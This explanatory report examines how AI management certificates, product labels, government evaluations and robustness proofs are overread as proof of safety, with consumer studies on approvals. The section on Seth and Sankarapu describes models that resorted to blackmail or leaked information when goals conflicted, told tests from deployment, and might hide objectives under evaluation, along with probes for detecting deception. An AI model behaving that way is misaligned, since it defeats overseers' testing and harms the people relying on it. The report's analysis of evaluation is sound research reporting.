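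Levels tell shoppers more and give makers a reason to exceed the minimum, but people tend to take a level as a measure of security. In Singapore, two-star and four-star cameras must meet the same 13 provisions, so four stars do not mean twice the protection. The extra stars make it more likely that a camera meets the provisions. Suppose that one in five makers who declare conformity is mistaken, and that one in twenty devices that pass laboratory tests does not conform. Then 80% of two-star cameras would meet the provisions, compared with 95% of four-star cameras. But makers choose which level to apply for, so a two-star camera whose maker did not want to pay for the tests may be just as good as a four-star one.

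A single label needs a sound check behind it because it gives buyers no other information. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office obtained Energy Star certification, the American mark for energy efficiency, for fictitious products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. Requiring independent tests makes such failures less likely, though it may also discourage manufacturers from applying. Research on shoppers has not yet settled whether single or graded labels are better. Chiang and colleagues found no significant difference between their effects on people's concerns.

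The information in Singapore's star ratings that is most useful to shoppers could be given in words instead. "Independently tested, updates until March 2030" or "maker's declaration, updates until March 2030" would fit on a box, and neither phrase suggests a degree of security. Levels suit business and government buyers better, because these buyers can ask for the security target and employ people who understand it.

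Some voluntary cybersecurity labels may become less useful in Europe. From 11 December 2027, products sold in the EU must comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, according to Digital Watch's *Finland implements national framework for EU Cyber Resilience Act*. If the law requires roughly what the Finnish and German labels certify, the German label will no longer distinguish a product, but the Finnish label will still show that someone other than the maker has checked the product.

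## Company certificates and test results cited as proof of safe AI

UL marks and cybersecurity labels apply to products. AI companies also cite two kinds of evidence that involve no decision about a product. One is an auditor's certification of how the company manages its AI work. The other is results from testers who left any decision about the product to others. Customers can easily take either as proof that the AI is safe.

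### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its work with AI. An auditor checks, for example, that the company assesses the risks of its AI, chooses controls to reduce them and monitors whether they work. The standard doesn't set a minimum accuracy for AI products or list the requests a chatbot must refuse.

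The certified organisation can be smaller than the company named in the press release. The AIQI Consortium, which works on AI standards and assessment, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* that it could be a single department. A new company may also qualify before it is fully operational, the consortium adds, if it can show that suitable procedures are in place.

Certification bodies must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces many of the clauses. The scope statement must describe the activities, products and services at each site without being misleading or ambiguous. The certificate must also give the edition of the standard, an expiry date and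 the version of the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company applies. A customer who has only the certificate must ask for that statement to see the controls.

The first audit has two stages. Auditors return in each of the next two years, and the company needs recertification before the third year ends. Before the audit, the company reports any material it considers too sensitive to show, which may include source code and raw data. If the certification body decides it can't do an adequate audit without that material, it must refuse to proceed. Otherwise, the company can earn the certificate without showing the auditors its source code.

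ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits putting a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, or anywhere else that people might take it to mean the product conforms. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A company may still state on packaging that it has a certified management system, but it must name the standard and the certification body and must not imply that the product is certified. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *SAC 02* (2026) applies a similar restriction to the marks of accreditors, the organisations that check certification bodies.

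These rules make sense because a company can follow its procedures and still sell a poor product. Suppose the maker of the invented X-ray software obtains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The company's procedures require it to set a minimum sensitivity, test each version against that minimum and record the result. It sets the minimum at 60%, and a new version finds 62% of collapsed lungs. A strict auditor might object that the company had assessed the risks carelessly in choosing 60%, but a lenient one could conclude that it had done what its procedures required. The invented product scheme, with its minimum of 85%, would reject the new version whatever the auditor thought.

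### From "management system" to "our products"

Automation Anywhere sells software, including AI agents, that automates office work. The certification body A-LIGN audited the company and issued a *Certificate of Registration* (2025), which can be compared with Automation Anywhere's press release announcing the result.

| | The certificate | The announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A management system "supporting" the company's AI products | A certification that "covers" the products |
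| Where the software runs | Cloud environments that the company manages | No restriction mentioned |
| What it means for the products | A-LIGN has certified none of them | It validates a commitment to "ethical, transparent, and secure AI systems" |

Both documents list nearly the same products. An auditor would understand "covers" to mean that the management system extends to the work on those products, but a bank choosing software would probably take it to mean that somebody had examined the products themselves. A bank that wanted to run the software on its own servers would also have to read the certificate to learn that its scope is limited to the company's cloud.

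IBM's article *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* (Gauthier and Leist) first correctly describes a certification of the management system for IBM's Granite language models. It then states that the certification "applies to IBM Granite language models" and gives customers a trusted foundation for using them in high-stakes fields such as healthcare. Auditors from the certification body Schellman found no non-conformities in a process that took less than three months. That is a good result for IBM's procedures, but it does not show how often Granite would give a hospital the wrong drug dose.

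Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, also correctly said that its certificate from Schellman was "for our AI management system". It described the certificate as independent validation of a framework whose elements include "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". Schellman confirmed that Anthropic has a process for such testing, but a hurried reader may conclude that Schellman verified that Claude behaves as intended. Customers could check the certificate on Anthropic's website. Anthropic's support page lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products and covers consumer products on a separate page, but the announcement doesn't make this distinction.

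The same substitution happens with older standards. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* describes "our products" as certified to ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. Lower on the page, it accurately describes the certificate as documenting an information security management system for OpenAI's API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) is better still, listing which audits apply to each product and explaining that a product is in scope when the assessed controls cover it. The list does not include the consumer version of ChatGPT.

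Press coverage can also leave out that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system. Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* attributes the certificate to two products in its headline. Some certification bodies encourage similar claims. A-LIGN's *You have completed ISO/IEC 42001 certification*, a guide for new holders, forbids them to imply that A-LIGN has certified a product, but it offers ready-made posts in which the holder announces that the certificate validates its commitment to data security and to "mitigating #cybersecurity risks". These posts shift the claim from AI management to security, which is only part of what ISO/IEC 42001 covers. A-LIGN also highly recommends a non-disclosure agreement before a holder shows anyone the certificate, because it contains sensitive information. Customers who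 follow the link in a post may therefore find it hard to see the scope. They can ask the certification body, which under ISO/IEC 17021-1 must normally disclose a certificate's scope and status on request.

A company can describe what its certificate covers precisely and briefly. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* explains that Amazon's cloud company holds a certificate for its AI management process over a listed set of services. It also warns customers that building on those services does not make them certified.

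### The PIP breast implants

A company's quality system can look sound even when its product is bad, as a serious case in medical devices shows. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants and sold them in many countries. EU law required a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, to assess such devices before sale. PIP appointed the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, which audited its quality system. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

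Elisabeth Schmitt had PIP implants fitted in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The German courts referred questions of EU law to the Court of Justice, which ruled on 16 February 2017 in case C-219/15. *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2017) records that TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, and that PIP knew about each visit in advance. TÜV Rheinland never looked at PIP's business records or ordered a check of the implants. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed which silicone PIP was using.

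The court held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check a maker's business records, as Scottish Legal News reported in *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. But if it has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also accepted that a notified body's role is to protect the people who end up with the device, but left national courts to decide whether a failure makes it liable to them, as the barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017) stress in their note *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*.

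National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, the highest civil court overturned a judgment in TÜV Rheinland's favour in 2018. The Paris court of appeal held the company liable for negligence in 2021, though further proceedings followed. A French criminal court had already convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

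PIP is a harder case than the AI announcements because nobody needed to misquote anything. Under EU law, the audit of PIP's quality system helped entitle it to put the CE marking on the implants themselves. A surgeon who took the marking to mean that an independent body had checked the product was reading it much as the law intended. The ISO rule against putting management-system marks on products would not have helped, because the CE marking is a product mark. The EU instead changed the inspections, through a regulation adopted two months after the judgment that requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples.

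Auditors of AI companies face a similar difficulty to TÜV Rheinland's. A developer could show them thorough test records for one model and give customers another, and auditors who never run the customers' model could not notice. Fraud on PIP's scale is rare. More likely, a team makes a late change to a model and skips the tests, while the written procedure remains unchanged. An auditor who samples records might catch that, but only after the model has been in use for months.

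### Evolv and the test that became a government test

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use AI to look for weapons at schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of falsely advertising that the scanners would find all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. The FTC cited several incidents, including one at a school where a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The proposed settlement would bar Evolv from making such claims without evidence and allow certain schools to cancel their contracts.

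The FTC's case concerned what the scanners could do. Earlier that year, the BBC had reported on Evolv's claim to investors that the UK government's National Protective Security Authority had tested its technology. The authority told the BBC that it did no such testing. A private company, Metrix NDT, had tested the scanners against a specification that the authority had written, and Evolv changed its wording.

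No public authority had judged the scanners good enough for a school. "Tested by the UK government" wrongly attributes Metrix NDT's testing to the government and could lead readers to think that officials were satisfied with the result. Even an accurate phrase, "tested to a government specification", would not show whether the scanners had performed well.

### What evaluators of frontier models decline to certify

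Government institutes do test the most capable, or "frontier", AI models, so the confusion is easier to fall into than in Evolv's case. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, wrote in its early publications that its evaluations were not comprehensive assessments and that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe". In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published a joint report on tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and warned readers not to take the findings as an indication that the model was safe or fit for release. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, wrote in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 that testing capabilities before deployment is not enough by itself to manage risk.

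Developers often describe government tests of their models accurately. When Anthropic announced the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it said that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes had jointly tested the model before deployment, and it did not claim their approval. Readers may still assume that a government would have objected if its tests had found a problem, but the institutes had no power to stop a release.

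*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. A developer might, for example, give evaluators one week with an early version. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They propose that auditors examine the whole organisation as well as the model, because tests of a model alone miss risks such as theft or unsafe use inside the company. The proposal would combine two kinds of evidence that companies now cite separately, and would also give auditors much deeper access than either usually involves.

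### Can a test show that a danger is absent?

Even with unlimited time to test a model, evaluators would find it much easier to show that it can do something dangerous than to show that it can't or won't. For example, one successful attempt is enough to show that a model can write working malicious code, but no number of failed attempts rules it out.

Statistics can put a limit on some risks. If a model refuses all of 3,000 requests for help with a weapon, the evaluators can be about 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than one such request in 1,000, because a model that complied with one in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of refusing 3,000 in a row (0.999 to the power of 3,000). A service that received a million such requests a day could still comply with nearly 1,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the evaluators' requests, but people trying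 to defeat the safeguards will look for ones that don't.

For some dangers even that limit fails. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, examine 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and find that they increasingly call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model would have a hidden objective if it pursued some goal that its developers did not intend and did not reveal it. Their argument that tests of behaviour can't supply this evidence goes as follows:

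1. A behavioural test records what a model does with the inputs that the testers give it.
2. A model with a hidden objective might behave well whenever it is under test.
3. Its record would then be the same as that of a model without one.
4. A clean record therefore can't show that the objective is absent.

The second step is questionable. Seth and Sankarapu support it with experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their instructions. The models could also distinguish a test from real deployment. That makes concealment possible, but doesn't show that it would always succeed.

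How much a passed test shows depends on how often a model with a hidden objective would manage to conceal it. Suppose evaluators start with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective, and that any model without one passes their tests. If a model with such an objective always hides it, a pass leaves the suspicion at 10%. If it slips up half the time, a pass lowers the suspicion to about 5% (5 in 95). So unless concealment is perfect, the tests provide some evidence and are worth running, even though they cannot verify that a model has no hidden objective. But nobody knows how often such models slip up, so evaluators can't calculate how much a pass should reassure them, and the rate may well fall as models improve.

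Seth and Sankarapu limit their argument to these high-consequence claims of absence. They consider behavioural tests often adequate for narrower claims, such as a limit on demographic bias or the presence of a capability, and they worry that readers will mistake their paper for a dismissal of testing. Defenders of these tests note that aviation and medical devices also rely on partial evidence set out in a structured safety case. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the ways they can, whereas no one has a comparable account of frontier AI. Their answer seems right for hidden objectives but is less convincing for ordinary errors, which evaluators can count in a model much as they can in a medical device.

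Seth and Sankarapu also propose looking inside the model. A "linear probe" is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, for instance to recognise when the model is being deceptive. In one set of experiments they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Researchers can also alter parts of this activity to see which affect refusals, and compare a model before and after safety training. Seth and Sankarapu want outside verifiers to repeat all three tests on a secure computer, against minimum scores that the developer can't lower, and to publish the result whatever it is.

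Verifiers seldom have the access this would need, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that the full procedure is not yet practical for the largest models. They consider the strongest objection to be that a probe can give repeatable results without measuring what matters. A certificate based on probes could then be overinterpreted as easily as one based on behaviour. Requiring three methods to agree reduces this risk, though all three could be wrong together.

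The paper lists other limitations. It checks the primary legal text of only four of the 21 instruments and relies on secondary sources for the rest. Its classification of each instrument depends partly on a judgement about what access verifiers ought to have. It has no data over time to show that the gap between legal demands and available evidence is growing. Its position would be revised if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone, or if looking inside models turned out to be no more informative than those tests.

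### A proof that covers small changes

Even the mathematical proofs that "certified robustness" methods provide cover little, because they apply only to changes within a calculated distance of a given input.

In a common method, randomised smoothing, the software adds random noise to an image many times, asks the classifier about each noisy copy and takes the most frequent answer. The more the copies agree, the further the image can change before another answer could win. Cullen and colleagues give the formula for that distance, the certified radius:

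radius = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ is a cautious low estimate of the share of copies that get the most frequent answer, and *p*₂ is a cautious high estimate of the share that get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 90% becomes about 1.28 and 10% about −1.28. With σ at 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32.

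For example, a grey X-ray might have 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixels. If an attacker changes every pixel equally, a certified radius of 0.32 covers a change of 0.32 ÷ 224 in each, which is about a third of one brightness step. If shifting the whole picture one pixel to the left changes each pixel by two steps, the distance is about 1.8, more than five times the certified radius, although a radiologist would see the same X-ray. Cullen and colleagues note that this kind of certificate is unlikely to cover geometric changes such as rotation. It also doesn't cover other kinds of attack, such as a hidden flaw planted during training.

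The proof is sound and its scope is unusually exact, but Cullen and colleagues suspect that current certificates may offer more "security theater" than security. They add that certificates can help an attacker by ruling out places to search for successful alterations. They think the only reliable, actionable information at present is the absence of a certificate, which means that an input's answer might be easy to change.

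### Approval before release, and the case for partial evidence

None of this evidence includes a public authority's decision that a model may go on sale. Some legislators want to add one. California's SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required third parties to make safety determinations. Its successor, SB-53, relies mainly on disclosure by developers. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff proposed in late 2026 but which has not been enacted, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The bill would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer.

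If a regulator approved a model, the company could truthfully say that the government had approved it, and somebody would be answerable for the decision. Approval would not by itself produce better evidence, because the regulator would have to rely on much the same tests, audits and documents, at least at first. The public would still read it as a stronger assurance than an institute's report. If the tests couldn't establish that a model had no hidden objective, the approval couldn't either. The regulator could state that limit in the approval, much as the FDA clears a device for a stated use.

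Companies and evaluators can reasonably reply that clearly labelled partial evidence is better than none. A developer criticised for every incomplete test might publish fewer of them. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit can reveal that nobody is responsible for investigating incidents, and a week of tests can reveal that a model helps with a cyberattack. Both findings are useful, even though a clean result from either the audit or the tests would prove little. Brundage and colleagues allow for partial evidence in their proposal, which grades levels of assurance and lets findings lapse when their stated conditions no longer hold.

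The reply holds only if customers are told the limits of the evidence. A-LIGN stated on Automation Anywhere's certificate that it had certified no products, but the company's announcement left that out. The UK and US institutes put their warning in a technical report that few users of Claude will open. When customers don't see these limits, partial evidence can do harm, because a customer who would have run a trial may decide that somebody else already has. Certification bodies could make this less likely by choosing the words that certificate holders must use in public. "A-LIGN has audited how we manage AI and has not tested our products" would fit in a press release, and a company embarrassed by that sentence could choose not to mention the certificate.

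## What people infer from approvals and labels: the experiments

Disclosing in a press release that the auditor did not test the products protects customers only if they notice and understand the disclosure. Researchers have tested how people interpret approvals and labels, mostly for prescription drugs, medical devices and smart-home gadgets. Some have also tested whether a short explanation corrects people's mistakes.

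These studies measure three different things: how much a label raises trust in a product, whether people misstate what the label covers, and whether the label changes their choices. Only misstating the coverage is scope creep. A shopper may be right to trust a tested camera more than an untested one, and a patient who is wrong about what the FDA checks may still take the same pills they would have taken otherwise.

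### What people think drug approval means

The best evidence on misstated scope concerns drugs. Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) describes an online experiment by the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin with 2,944 US adults, which included true-or-false questions about drug approval. Of the participants, 39% thought that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% thought that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Both beliefs are false, because the FDA approves a drug when its benefits outweigh its harms, even if the benefits are modest. Some participants were probably guessing, since each question had only two possible answers, and only a minority held each belief.

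The FDA later surveyed a nationally representative group of 1,744 adults. *FDA Survey Finds Americans Don't Really Understand Drug Approvals* (Brennan, 2019) reports that more than half knew the agency weighs a drug's benefits against its risks. But only 25.1% understood that an approved drug won't necessarily help most people who take it, and 17.5% thought it would cure their condition. At least a quarter of the group therefore knew the approval standard but misjudged what it implies.

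Cancer patients showed the same mixture in *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, a qualitative study. Almost all of them knew that the FDA approves new cancer drugs, but few knew that it has several ways to do so. Many described approval fairly accurately, while others took it to mean that a drug "helps most people" or is better than the standard treatment. Some expected much less, and one said that approval did not mean a drug would be right for them.

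Doctors and pharmacists misunderstand FDA approval too. Kesselheim, Woloshin and colleagues surveyed 692 US internists and specialists, 60% of those they contacted, for *Physicians' Knowledge About FDA Approval Standards* (2016). Herink, Johnston and colleagues asked 226 clinical pharmacists the same questions for *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* (2022).

| Answer | Doctors | Pharmacists |
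|---|---|---|
| Approval means the drug is as effective as others for the same condition (wrong) | 73% | 42% |
| Approval means the benefits outweigh the harms (right) | 85% | 91% |
| Approval requires a statistically significant result, a clinically important one, or both (counted as wrong) | 94% | 83% |
| At least two of these three questions right | 27% | 58% |
| Preferred the "breakthrough" drug to an equivalent one | 94% | 88.5% |

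Pharmacists did better, as their training would suggest, but only 9.6% of those invited replied, and people interested in drug regulation may have been more likely to do so. The question about required results understates what both groups knew. The FDA can sometimes approve a drug on weaker evidence, so the researchers counted "neither" as the right answer, and a doctor who knew only the usual practice would have got it wrong. Believing that approved drugs are equally effective is a clearer mistake, since a company may have to show only that its drug beats a placebo.

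The FDA can designate a drug a "breakthrough therapy" on preliminary evidence that it may improve on existing treatments. Participants in one survey chose between two hypothetical drugs that both met this definition. The survey called one a breakthrough drug and described the other as having promising early results but no proven effect on survival or symptoms. Because this compares a flattering name with a frank description, the results can't show how much the name attracted people and how much the description put them off. Buyers face a similar comparison when one product displays a mark and its competitor publishes the limits of its evidence. A later survey, *Physician Perceptions of the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy Designation*, found that doctors were still more likely than not to misunderstand the term.

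Doctors say they understand the FDA's approval of drugs better than its approval of devices, the category that includes medical AI. *Physicians' Perspectives On FDA Regulation Of Drugs And Medical Devices* (Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 509 internists, cardiologists and oncologists. Of these, 41% reported at least a moderate understanding of how the FDA approves drugs, but only 17% said the same about devices. The doctors rated themselves, so they may have understated or overstated their understanding, and the response rate was 39%, according to FDAnews' *Survey Says Physicians Have Limited Understanding of FDA Drug, Device Approvals*. UCSF, the university behind the survey, suggests in *Physician Survey Shows Lack of Understanding of the FDA's Approval Process* that doctors may think the data behind these decisions are more rigorous than they are.

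### Approval and trust in medical AI

Experiments on medical AI mostly measure trust and preference, not understanding. In the largest, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person chose between two hypothetical visits, six times. Six features of the visits varied randomly and independently, including whether the FDA had approved the AI and whether the Mayo Clinic, a famous American hospital group, had certified it. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature alone raised the chance that people would choose a visit.

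| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI performs about as well as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| A clinician is present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
| AI trained on data representing the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
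| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 points |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | +11.1 points |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | +7.8 points |

People had to choose one visit from each pair, so they chose the average visit half the time. An effect of 11.1 points therefore means they chose FDA-approved AI about 56% of the time and unapproved AI about 44% of the time. Approval made them more likely to choose an AI even though they could already see how well it performed. They may have thought the FDA checks things other than accuracy, or that its approval made the performance figure more believable. Both inferences would be sensible, so the result is not evidence of scope creep.

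Respondents gave equal weight to the FDA and the Mayo Clinic. The survey did not explain what either had assessed, so respondents may have been reacting to two respected names. They gave less weight to the local hospital, although only a local check could show that the AI works on the patients it will actually see. Bracic and colleagues also note that local review may be the most relevant to individual patients.

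Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, came closer to testing how approval affects readers. They showed 340 US patients information labels for a hypothetical smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In one experiment, patients compared 16 pairs of labels. Adding information about regulatory approval made them 19 percentage points more likely to trust the app, the largest effect of the eight kinds of information tested. It also made them 13 points more likely to choose to use the app.

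In the other experiment, patients rated four labels one at a time, which is closer to how they would come across a real device. Information about approval multiplied the odds of a stronger intention to use the app by 1.73 and the odds of wanting a second opinion by 0.63. For someone with a 65% chance of saying they would use the app and a 65% chance of wanting a second opinion, information about approval would raise the first figure to about 76% and lower the second to about 54%.

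Approval also doubled the odds that patients would agree more strongly that the label gave them all the information they needed (odds ratio 2.05), but it had no detectable effect on whether the label helped them decide if the app should be used in their care. A mark that makes people feel fully informed could discourage them from looking up its scope, though the experiment did not test this.

In the one-at-a-time experiment, trust in the app's results rose too little to rule out chance. That may understate the effect, because the researchers adjusted for how credible patients found the label, and approval made the label more credible. The patients were volunteers from a health research registry, and 78% had at least a bachelor's degree. Education may not protect people from over-reading a mark. In the comparison of pairs, approval raised trust by 25 points among patients with high health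 literacy and by 14 points among those with low health literacy, similar to the experiment with organic dishes in France, where the people best equipped to read the label also responded more strongly to it.

*Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey that described an AI tool for finding diabetic eye disease to 982 US adults. Of these, 67% said it was fairly or very true that FDA approval of the tool was important to them. People who were comfortable with the tool cared more about approval, though the researchers had expected them to care less. One explanation is that people use approval as a stand-in for safety and effectiveness. The survey didn't ask what respondents thought approval involved, so it can't show whether they were mistaken about it.

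All three studies blur the distinction between approval and clearance, although the FDA clears nearly all AI devices and approves very few. Bracic and colleagues included the question "Is AI FDA approved?" in their table of features. Zhu and colleagues defined regulatory approval to include clearance and certification. Carmona Clavijo and colleagues describe clearance as an evaluation of safety and effectiveness, which is broader than a finding of substantial equivalence. None of the experiments compared "cleared" with "approved". The results apply to most AI devices on sale if people treat the two words alike, but they probably overstate how much a lawful claim would reassure people if "cleared" sounds weaker.

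### What security labels lead shoppers to believe

Chiang and colleagues tested whether a security label reassures people about more than security. They randomly assigned 179 US adults to seven groups. Each group read about a government labelling scheme and saw a smart speaker in its box, with or without the label. More than 75% of those who saw no label were at least somewhat concerned about the speaker's security and privacy, compared with fewer than 45% of those who saw one. The label cut the odds of greater concern by about three quarters, for both security and privacy.

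The fall in concern about privacy is not clear evidence of a halo effect, because participants had already read that the scheme's purpose was to "increase the security and privacy transparency" of smart-home devices. They were right to think it had something to do with privacy. To detect a halo effect, an experiment would have to describe the scheme as covering only security.

The experiment also compared schemes in which makers vouch for their own products with schemes that require an outside audit, and found no detectable difference in concern. With about 26 people in each group, it could easily have missed one. The estimates for security are compatible with an audit cutting the odds of greater concern by nearly half or raising them by about 70%. The researchers did not test whether participants had understood the description, so some may not have noticed who did the checking.

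Chiang and colleagues nevertheless recommend audits, arguing that people who relax equally under both kinds of scheme need the stricter check behind the label. That makes sense for shoppers' safety, but if shoppers really don't respond to audits, makers who pay for them under a voluntary scheme get nothing extra in return.

The Australian government's behavioural economics team ran a much larger trial, which measured both choices and understanding. In *Stay Smart*, Breckenridge, McCormick and colleagues (2022) showed 5,943 adults an imaginary online shop for televisions, watches, home hubs or light bulbs. Each person made ten choices among three devices that varied in price, features and security label. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three label designs. One had up to four shields, with more shields for higher security. The other two gave the date until which the maker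 guaranteed security updates, one in plain text and the other with a shield icon.

A label raised the chance that people would choose a device by 13 to 19 percentage points, and the graded shields had the largest effect. People were also more likely to misread the shields than the dates. Although 80% understood that more shields meant better security, 56% thought that four shields meant four times as much security as one. 24% thought that the device had won an award, and 14% thought it could never be hacked. Conversely, 49% took a single shield to mean poor security, when it meant that the device had reached a baseline that might be adequate.

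People understood the dates better, and 85% knew they referred to security updates. Even so, 33% thought the label came with an extended warranty, and 20% thought the device would stop working on the date shown.

One result separates the effect of the shield icon from that of the text beside it. The trial ran in July 2021 and included labels that guaranteed updates only until June 2021. In plain text, this expired guarantee made people no more likely to choose a device than no label did. With the shield icon, the same guarantee raised the chance slightly, by 4 points.

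Nobody explained the labels to participants beforehand, and Breckenridge and colleagues expect misunderstandings to fade as people become familiar with the labels. The black triangle that the EU puts on medicines under additional monitoring suggests that familiarity helps only up to a point. *What are the patients' and health care professionals' understanding and behaviors*, a survey with 2,918 responses, found that 48% of people who had seen the triangle before understood it, compared with 24% of those who hadn't. People who had noticed it may also have already known more about medicines. The typical misreading was that the medicine was toxic or caused more side effects than others, so a symbol can also make a product seem worse than the symbol's meaning justifies.

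### Labels for trustworthy AI

Labels that call an AI system trustworthy have produced mixed results. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Labels raised trust and willingness to use AI in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations, with a stronger effect when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about data protection more than worries about the system's performance.

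*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski et al., 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but trust rose among people who trusted the issuing organisation. Participants most wanted a seal showing that somebody had verified the system, but they understood this kind least. The certificate in the robo-adviser experiment had also made little difference.

The reputation of the issuer may explain part of the difference between these studies and the medical ones. Americans know the FDA and many know the Mayo Clinic, whereas the robo-adviser's certificate came from an unnamed "reliable agency". If so, a new AI certifier would at first have little influence on the public, and a famous company that put its existing mark on AI products would have more. People could then expect the mark to mean the same thing on an AI product as on a toaster or tree lights, even though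 the certificate covers something else. No experiment has tested this with a mark such as UL's.

### Do people act on what they say?

None of these experiments involved a real purchase or medical visit. Breckenridge and colleagues cite research in which choice experiments correctly predicted about 80% of people's later actions. They also cite an estimate that people overstate what they would pay by around 21% when no money changes hands. In their trial, people would have paid an extra 322 to 377 Australian dollars for a labelled television. Correcting for this leaves about 270 to 310 dollars, which still seems a lot for sets priced from 1,000 to 1,800 dollars. The imaginary shop showed no brands and little product information, so the label stood out more than it would in a real shop.

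Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Chiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which the US Cyber Trust Mark changed final purchasing decisions only among people who already had some background in cybersecurity. A label may therefore make people less worried without making them buy.

For medical AI, what patients stop doing may matter more. Zhu and colleagues measured only the wish for a second opinion, but a patient who doesn't seek one loses a chance to catch the app's mistakes. Whether that matters depends on how often the app is wrong and what the second opinion would cost. Fewer unnecessary appointments would be welcome, but the experiment can't distinguish unnecessary appointments from useful ones.

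### Disclaimers and explanations

Printing a mark's limits beside it may do little to stop people from reading the mark too broadly, as studies of US dietary supplements suggest. Supplement labels may carry health claims if they add the sentence "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration." Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston reviewed studies of how consumers react to this disclaimer. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* reports that people often failed to notice it or said that it didn't change their view. When researchers randomly showed people products with or without the disclaimer, their perceptions differed little. Many people who saw it still believed that the FDA had evaluated the product.

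The trade magazine MM+M adds that many consumers dismissed the disclaimer as legal self-protection, whereas FDA approval made products seem safer. So approval improved people's opinion of a product, but a label stating that nobody had checked its claims did not lower it.

A disclaimer can even make the evidence for a claim seem stronger. FDA's *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims* tested ways of telling shoppers how strong the scientific evidence for a health claim was, on a scale from A to D. Disclaimers in words alone had no consistent effect on how people rated the evidence for supplements. In another format, disclaimers on claims at levels A and B raised the ratings they were meant to lower. A plausible reason is that a qualification such as "good but not conclusive" sounds like praise to someone who had not thought about the evidence. Graded assurance levels for AI could have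 the same effect.

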